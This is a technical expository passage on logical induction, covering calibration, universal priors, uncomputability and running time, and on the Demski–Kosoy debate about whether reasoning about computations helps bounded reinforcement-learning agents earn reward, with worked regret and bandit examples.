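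Suppose the price of each sentence about π stays at 10 cents for a long time before a proof settles it. After that, the false sentences never cost more than 10 cents, and the true ones never cost less. If these bounds also hold from day $n$ onward, both formulas give 10 cents, so the price on day $n$ must already approach 10 cents. Preemptive learning doesn't guarantee that the prices will ever reach this value. That requires the theorem about pseudorandom sequences and its assumption that nobody can efficiently predict the digits.

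### Bias and feedback

Some sequences aren't pseudorandom even though every sentence in them is unpredictable. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, sentence 1 depends on whether a late digit of π is even, the next 10 sentences all depend on another late digit, the next 100 on a third, and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, the right price for each sentence is 50 cents. But if all 1,000 sentences in the fourth group are true, about 90% or more of the first 1,111 are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the share falls to 10% or less. Prices of 50 cents therefore look badly wrong most of the time, although no efficient trader could have improved them.

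A fair test has to leave time for feedback. Suppose an efficient rule selects sentences so far apart that a computer can settle each one before the next one's turn. Let $w_i$ be the weight that the rule gives to sentence $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the sentence is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. If the weights have an infinite sum, then

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\phi_i)-t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} \to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

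In the long run, the average price of the selected sentences matches the fraction that are true, even if that fraction keeps changing.

Kusum's predictor, which uses a reflective oracle, is calibrated on every sequence of bits. Its task is easier in one way than predicting mathematical facts, because it always receives each bit before it has to predict the next. In mathematics, the answer to a question may arrive long after thousands of similar questions have come up.

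### Logical inductors and the universal prior

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, $P_\infty(\phi)$, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. These limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability, and they equal 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.

The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between zero and one. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. In worlds where the sentence is true, those shares would be worth an unlimited amount.

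The final prices can also serve to predict observations. Take yes-or-no symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ that the axioms don't mention, and let each stand for one bit of a data stream. For any string of bits $\sigma$, let $P_\infty(\sigma)$ be the final price of the sentence that the data start with $\sigma$. For example, $P_\infty(01101)$ is the final price of "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$, and not $b_4$, and $b_5$". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any universal semimeasure $M$, there is a constant $C > 0$ such that

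$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma) \quad\text{for every finite string of bits } \sigma.$$

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, has "at least" in place of "greater than". The difference doesn't matter, since one can always choose a smaller $C$. The 2016 paper adds that $M$ does not in turn dominate the final prices, because for every constant $C > 0$, however large, some string $\sigma$ has $P_\infty(\sigma) > C\cdot M(\sigma)$.

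The log loss of the final prices exceeds that of $M$ by at most $\log_2(1/C)$ bits on any sequence, which is 10 bits if $C$ is 1/1,024. Their loss on the halting list therefore also grows only logarithmically. Their loss can also be lower than $M$'s by any number of bits, depending on the string.

They do better on certain strings from mathematics. A *completion* of Peano arithmetic adds either $\phi$ or its negation for every undecided sentence $\phi$, without creating a contradiction. We can write a completion as an infinite stream with one bit per sentence. $M$ gives the set of all such streams probability zero, because no machine fed with coin flips has any chance of printing a completion.

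The final prices give this set a positive probability. A program can list the conditions the stream has to meet, such as "the bit for each axiom is 1" and "a sentence and its negation have different bits", and these conditions are consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such list, the final price of the first $n$ conditions all holding stays above some fixed positive number, however large $n$ is.

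So although $M$ can learn to predict which statements the axioms prove, it is a poor starting point for beliefs about which statements are true. Conditioning $M$ on one more axiom each day to get such beliefs can give erratic results, because it requires dividing by the probability that all the axioms so far hold, which goes to zero.

$M$ has the advantage of being lower semicomputable, whereas an estimate of a final price may be too high or too low. But $M$'s predictions, like the final prices, are only limit computable.

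The comparison with $M$ also applies only to the final prices. A method that predicts the next bit from the prices on day $n$, or on any other day that a program selects, is computable, so by Putnam's diagonal argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns.

### How long it takes

None of these results determines when the prices become good. We could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from one day of bad prices. The proof for the construction also allows traders very large gains. For trader number 20 with a budget of 10 dollars, it limits the gains only to $3\times2^{30}$ dollars, or about 3.2 billion.

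Even a better algorithm could not come with a computable timetable for the prices of provable sentences. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable sentence and every level below a dollar, a day after which the price stays above that level. Given any sentence, we could then search for a proof while checking whether its price is ever below a level after the day calculated for that level. If the sentence is provable, we would find the proof. If it isn't, its final price is below a dollar, so we would eventually see the price below one of these levels after its day. We could therefore determine whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general.

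The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To check a candidate list of prices, it considers every combination of truth values for the sentences that the large trader might trade. With 300 sentences there are about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a vast number of candidate lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's method, an ideal that later inspired more practical methods.

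The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to use its computing time on. The basic criterion involves no actions or rewards, so it doesn't show whether these probabilities would help an agent get more reward.

### Why nobody can compute the final probabilities

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that the final probabilities cannot be calculated directly. They start from two demands that Putnam made of a formal theory of scientific reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it should at least include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable.

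Mercier and colleagues show that no probability assignment definable in arithmetic can give every true statement of arithmetic a probability of one and so leave only claims about the physical world uncertain. An assignment is definable in arithmetic if some formula about whole numbers specifies its values to any accuracy, whether or not a program could calculate them. Such a formula could be used to express "sentence number $x$ has probability one" in the language of arithmetic. This would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

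A weaker approach requires a probability of one only for provable sentences. It also requires that if the axioms prove two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Mercier and colleagues construct limit-computable assignments that meet these requirements. They go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless the axioms and previously accepted sentences refute it. Accepted sentences get probability one and all others get zero. A program can approximate this by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a refutation. Averaging several of these assignments gives less extreme probabilities.

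However, no assignment of this kind is computable. If one were, a program could go through the sentences and keep either each sentence or its negation, so that everything it had kept had a positive joint probability. The result would be a computable completion of Peano arithmetic, which would contradict Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. No program can approximate the probabilities from below either. If a program could do this, it could also compute them to any accuracy, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to one, and so a lower bound for the negation gives an upper bound for the sentence.

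A logical inductor can be computable on every day without contradicting these results, because its prices on a given day don't meet their conditions. On each day, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many theorems. The prices can also break the laws of probability, as on a possible day 17 that Garrabrant and colleagues describe, when "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 12 cents while $\psi$ alone costs 1 cent. Only the final prices give every theorem a probability of one, and they are limit computable but not computable, which the results for the weaker approach allow.

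The final prices also don't give every arithmetical truth a probability of one. Suppose it is true but unprovable that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. A computer can check the claim for each odd number, so the final price of each case is one dollar. But the final price of the general statement is less than a dollar. Some theories of probability require the probability of the general statement to equal the limit of the probability that its first n cases are all true, as n grows. Mercier and colleagues prove that this requirement, together with the weaker approach, forces every arithmetical truth to have probability one, so the probabilities are no longer definable in arithmetic. Logical inductors avoid this by not meeting the requirement.

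Mercier and colleagues find limit computable probabilities unsatisfying because no finite amount of computing shows how close an estimate is to its limit. For beings with finite time, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." The theorems about prices on day $n$ partly answer this objection by guaranteeing that the prices for whole sequences of sentences eventually become good long before the proofs arrive. The objection still applies to any single sentence on any particular day, because nobody can calculate when these guarantees take effect.

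## Does reasoning about computations help an agent earn reward?

A logical inductor learns mathematics from a list of theorems, but its guarantees concern prices, and an agent with good prices could still act badly. In 2019 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy debated whether a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing time needs logic at all. The limit matters because AIXI, which is logically omniscient, would gain nothing from practising chess once it knew the rules.

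### Practising on computations

Demski started with the puzzle of why prediction seems useful to an agent that cares only about reward, since the agent could instead judge its strategies by the average reward they bring. One reason is that an agent can make and check thousands of predictions just by watching. Although predicting is a different task from earning reward, hypotheses that predict well often guide actions well too.

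Demski argued that an agent could also practice on computations. It could make up mathematical puzzles by guessing what a program will output, then running the program to check. Methods that work on programs it can run may also work on programs it has no time to run. In chess, an agent might learn the rules from an explanation and then improve by playing through games in its head. Its progress would depend on thinking time rather than on the number of real games, and it might play well in its first real game.

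This was an intuition, too imprecise to prove. Demski also saw that a strategy can make predictions internally, so a theory that counts only reward may be unable to show that prediction, let alone logic, has any value of its own. Demski considered this a weakness of such theories.

### Regret as the standard

Kosoy prefers to begin with what an agent should achieve and to leave its inner workings open. The usual measure in learning theory is *regret*, the reward an agent loses because it didn't know from the start which environment it was in. If the best policy for the true environment earns $V^*$ per step on average, the regret after $T$ steps is

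$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

An agent learns a class of environments if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$, in every one of them. For example, a bound of $10\sqrt{T}$ allows a total regret of 1,000 after 10,000 steps, or 0.1 per step, and 10,000 after a million steps, or 0.01 per step.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research programme, similarly says that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. The theory includes prediction because Kosoy's proofs of regret bounds use Thompson sampling, which relies on a model of the environment. Kosoy knew of no similar reason to include logic, but was interested in being proved wrong.

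AIXI doesn't meet this standard. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the agent's first move sends it to heaven or hell forever. The move that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other, so no agent can have low regret in both. Both environments are computable, so AIXI has no regret bound that covers its whole class of hypotheses. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because the agent can't calculate which environment it is in.

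Another of Kosoy's examples is a terminal that gives reward only after the agent enters the right password. A 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the environment, but it has 1,048,576 possible values, so an agent needs about half a million attempts on average to guess it. The regret therefore can't stay within a bound that grows only moderately with description length.

Calculation becomes valuable if we change this example slightly, so that the terminal displays a hash of the password and the agent knows the hash function. With a computer, the agent can hash every possible password before trying any, then enter the right one on its first attempt. Reasoning about computations can clearly reduce the experience an agent needs. The dispute is about whether a theory of this reduction needs formal logic.

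### Where Demski and Kosoy disagree

Kosoy pointed out that an agent can run any program only for a limited time, but doubted that using logic to prove theorems about the programs it can't finish running would lead to anything tractable that a simpler theory without logic couldn't also provide. Demski answered that the agent could instead test its ways of reasoning on programs that finish, and apply the successful ones to harder programs. Kosoy agreed that this idea had merit, but still saw no need to study it with formal logic.

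Kosoy and Demski differed more over situations that an agent meets for the first time, such as a single game between two agents that can read each other's programs. Kosoy would study a population of learning agents that meet in pairs for many such games, so that they learn from experience how to interpret a program. Demski didn't want the designer to have to supply a series of examples of the same problem. He thought a sophisticated agent should find similar situations among those it can calculate, and treat them as earlier rounds.

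Kosoy objected that without any training the agent couldn't even discover the rules of chess. Demski agreed, but thought the agent should need only enough training to learn the rules, not to learn to play well. That seems a reasonable demand, but a regret bound for large $T$ does not express it, because such a bound allows the agent to play its first game badly.

Demski and Kosoy also drew different lessons from logical induction. Demski valued it for clarifying what it means to make good estimates of whether a mathematical statement is true, which people can do even though they can't be running the logical induction algorithm. Kosoy said logical induction had encouraged a move towards incomplete hypotheses, but that its logic wasn't the important part.

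### Hypotheses that leave something open

An incomplete hypothesis, such as "every even bit copies the bit before it", describes some regularities of the environment and leaves the rest open. Limited agents need such hypotheses because a complete description of the real world is usually too complicated for them to use. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory for analysing learning agents in this situation.

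Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a precise definition for *bandits*, which are problems where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions and no choice affects the later options. A hypothesis $h$ assigns to each action $x$ a set $h(x)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary may pick any distribution from the set, so the best reward that the agent can guarantee itself per step is

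$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P\in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(x,y)],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for action $x$ and outcome $y$. Suppose the true hypothesis is that slot machine A pays between 0.6 and 0.9 on average, and machine B between 0.2 and 1. Machine A guarantees 0.6 and machine B only 0.2, so $V_h$ is 0.6. Regret now means falling short of 0.6 per step. An agent that always plays A has no regret, even if B would have paid 1 every time.

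Kosoy introduced this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and proved that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of such problems. But the paper gave no guarantee about the algorithm's computing time. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner can run in polynomial time and still keep regret growing like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. They also showed that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard.

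In the special case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. A simple version of the learner keeps a provisional set of average outcomes it considers possible for each action. It chooses the action with the best worst case within this set, repeats it for $n$ rounds, and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it.

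Averaging over $n$ rounds leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which can reduce the reward by that much in every round. The learner also loses up to about $n$ in each block that leads to an enlargement, but few blocks do. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most $n + T/\sqrt{n}$. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds and $n = 10{,}000$, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm reduces the growth from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 in this example.

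The learner may never discover all the equations. If the adversary never uses some of the outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the learner can ignore those outcomes without losing reward.

Actions in a bandit problem have no lasting consequences, so these theorems don't cover the kind of environment AIXI faces. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* proposes extending them to reinforcement learning in future work. It notes that an existing result can be read as such an extension, but with bounds that grow with the number of states and actions.

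### A reward learner with a computer

During the exchange with Demski, Kosoy proposed *Turing reinforcement learning*, in which a reward learner is attached to a computer. Besides acting in the world, the agent can run any program on the computer for a limited time and observe the output. Its prior rules out different answers from the same program. The prior may also contain some simple facts about what programs mean, but nothing as powerful as the ability to prove theorems from the axioms of arithmetic.

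The agent's hypotheses can then describe part of the world by naming a program, as in "the teacher's verdict is the output of program $P$". The agent can consider this hypothesis before it knows what $P$ outputs. It decides which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance which hypotheses the agent will spend its computing time on.

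Kosoy illustrated the advantage with two programs that compute the same function. $P_1$ is short but slow, and $P_2$ is long but fast. Because $P_1$ is short, the agent needs little experience to learn the hypothesis $H_1$, that the world behaves like $P_1$. But it can't use $H_1$ well, because $P_1$'s output arrives too late. The hypothesis $H_2$, that the world behaves like $P_2$, would be easy to use, but $P_2$ is so long that learning $H_2$ directly would take a lot of experience. The agent can instead use its spare time to learn the purely mathematical statement $M$, that the two programs agree. Together, $H_1$ and $M$ are as useful as $H_2$.

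As a numerical example, suppose the teacher in the primality quiz now asks only about odd numbers below a million that pass the Fermat test to base 2. Half the time the teacher picks a random prime, and otherwise one of the 245 composite numbers that pass. The agent has time for only 200 arithmetic operations before it must answer, but it has a free minute between questions.

- $P_1$ counts how many numbers from 1 to $n$ divide $n$, and answers "prime" if there are exactly two. It fits on one line but takes up to a million divisions.
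- $P_2$ runs the Fermat test and then looks for $n$ in a list of the 245 exceptions. The list takes 4,900 bits, at 20 bits per number. The test needs about 20 squarings and the search at most 8 comparisons.

An agent that learns only from rewards can do no better than answer "prime" to every unfamiliar number and memorise the exceptions. It loses one reward the first time each of the 245 exceptions comes up, and it needs about 3,000 questions on average to see them all.

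An agent with a computer can run $P_1$ on old questions during the breaks and notice that the output always matches the rewarded answer. Suppose it takes 100 questions to become confident of $H_1$. By then it has met about 45 of the exceptions and lost a reward on each. It can now run $P_1$ on every number in the range that passes the Fermat test, which takes about 38 billion divisions, or 38 seconds at a billion per second. This gives it the full list of exceptions before the next question, so it makes no more mistakes and avoids losing about 200 more rewards.

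(Number theorists know fast tests that need no long list. An agent that discovered one could also deal with a teacher who kept moving on to larger numbers, where memorised exceptions would be of no use.)

Both agents eventually earn the full reward, so their long-run averages are the same. Reasoning only helps an agent get there sooner. AIXI doesn't benefit from learning $M$, because it ignores running time and the two programs make the same predictions.

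Kosoy suggested turning the example into a general requirement. An agent should be able to exploit any true combination of a mathematical hypothesis $M$ and a physical hypothesis $H$, once it has run enough computational experiments relative to the complexity of $M$ and has enough experience of the world relative to the complexity of $H$. Kosoy thought a rigorous version was plausible, but did not prove that any agent meets the requirement.

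### Metacognitive agents

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal *metacognitive agents*, because "reinforcement learning" suggests that the agent can learn everything by trial and error, but traps make that impossible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* extends the idea to the agent's beliefs about the world. The prior over environments can itself be a program, such as one that samples from a version of Solomonoff's prior. What the agent should expect after an action is then a fact about a computation, usually one too long to finish. The agent can learn about that computation by running other programs.

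The agent can experiment with computations even if the world is full of traps, as long as running a program rarely does lasting harm. It can't safely test whether a fall from a cliff is deadly, but it can learn to plan better with the beliefs it already has about cliffs. Kosoy describes the assumption that most computations are harmless as an approximation, and it fails when the agent is in front of the box with the thermometer.

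No program computes the truth about all computations, so any complete hypothesis the agent could use would be incorrect. The proposal therefore relies on incomplete hypotheses, which is why the work on bandits is relevant.

Kosoy objects to using logical induction for such an agent because it lacks guarantees about reward and speed, and because it receives theorems in a fixed order. In the quiz, the agent needs facts about 78,742 particular numbers, and a list of all theorems in order of proof length would bury those facts among countless others. Kosoy adds that a logical inductor doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

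These criticisms are fair if the aim is an agent that earns reward. They don't show that logical induction fails at its own task, and no comparable theorem exists yet for Kosoy's alternative. In later notes, Kosoy discusses what such a theorem should say and looks for a standard between two extremes. A standard that treats program outputs as permanently unknown would be too weak, because an agent could meet it without using its computer. If the agent were instead compared with one that already knows every output, no feasible agent could meet the standard, and it would lead back to something like AIXI.

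The notes also define what it would mean for an agent to use its discoveries about computations in later learning, and sketch how an agent could handle traps. One version of the theory does not require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt, whereas a logical inductor's prices cover such programs. Kosoy's undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists metacognitive agents among the current priorities of a small research group. It describes what the theory would explain but reports no theorem about these agents.

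### Facts that never matter, and facts that matter later

Some mathematical facts never affect an agent's reward, such as the digit of π at position $10^{1000}$ in a world where nothing depends on it. By Kosoy's definition, an agent has learned that this digit is a 7 if its behaviour is optimal given that the digit is a 7. But the same behaviour is also optimal given that the digit is a 3, so the agent would count as having learned both. This is harmless when the definition is used as a standard for earning reward, since neither belief would change what the agent earns, but it makes the definition a poor account of mathematical knowledge. A logical inductor's probability of about 10% for each possible digit is more informative.

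Demski's argument gives an agent a reason to study such digits anyway, if doing so improves methods it also uses elsewhere. Any gain in reward would then come from applying the improved methods to other facts.

When a fact will affect the reward only later, an agent has to decide when to calculate it. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) studies agents that choose which computations to run before they act. One of its proofs compares an agent that computes first with an agent that takes the same action immediately and computes afterwards. The second agent does at least as well, because the computations still relevant after the action are a subset of those the first agent ran. In the quiz without a deadline, an agent that waits for the question needs at most a million divisions to answer it. Preparing the whole list takes 38 billion, most of them for numbers the teacher may never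 ask about.

A deadline can reverse this. Suppose an agent has learned the teacher's rule in lessons without time pressure, and the teacher then asks a single question about a number from the same range, with time for only 200 operations. The agent is certain to answer correctly if it prepared the list in advance, but has to guess if it waited. This is the kind of first attempt that Demski had in mind, and the agent could get it right without any earlier reward for a quick answer. A regret bound of $10\sqrt{T}$ would not require a correct answer, because the question is worth only one reward and the bound already allows a loss of 1,000 after 10,000 steps.
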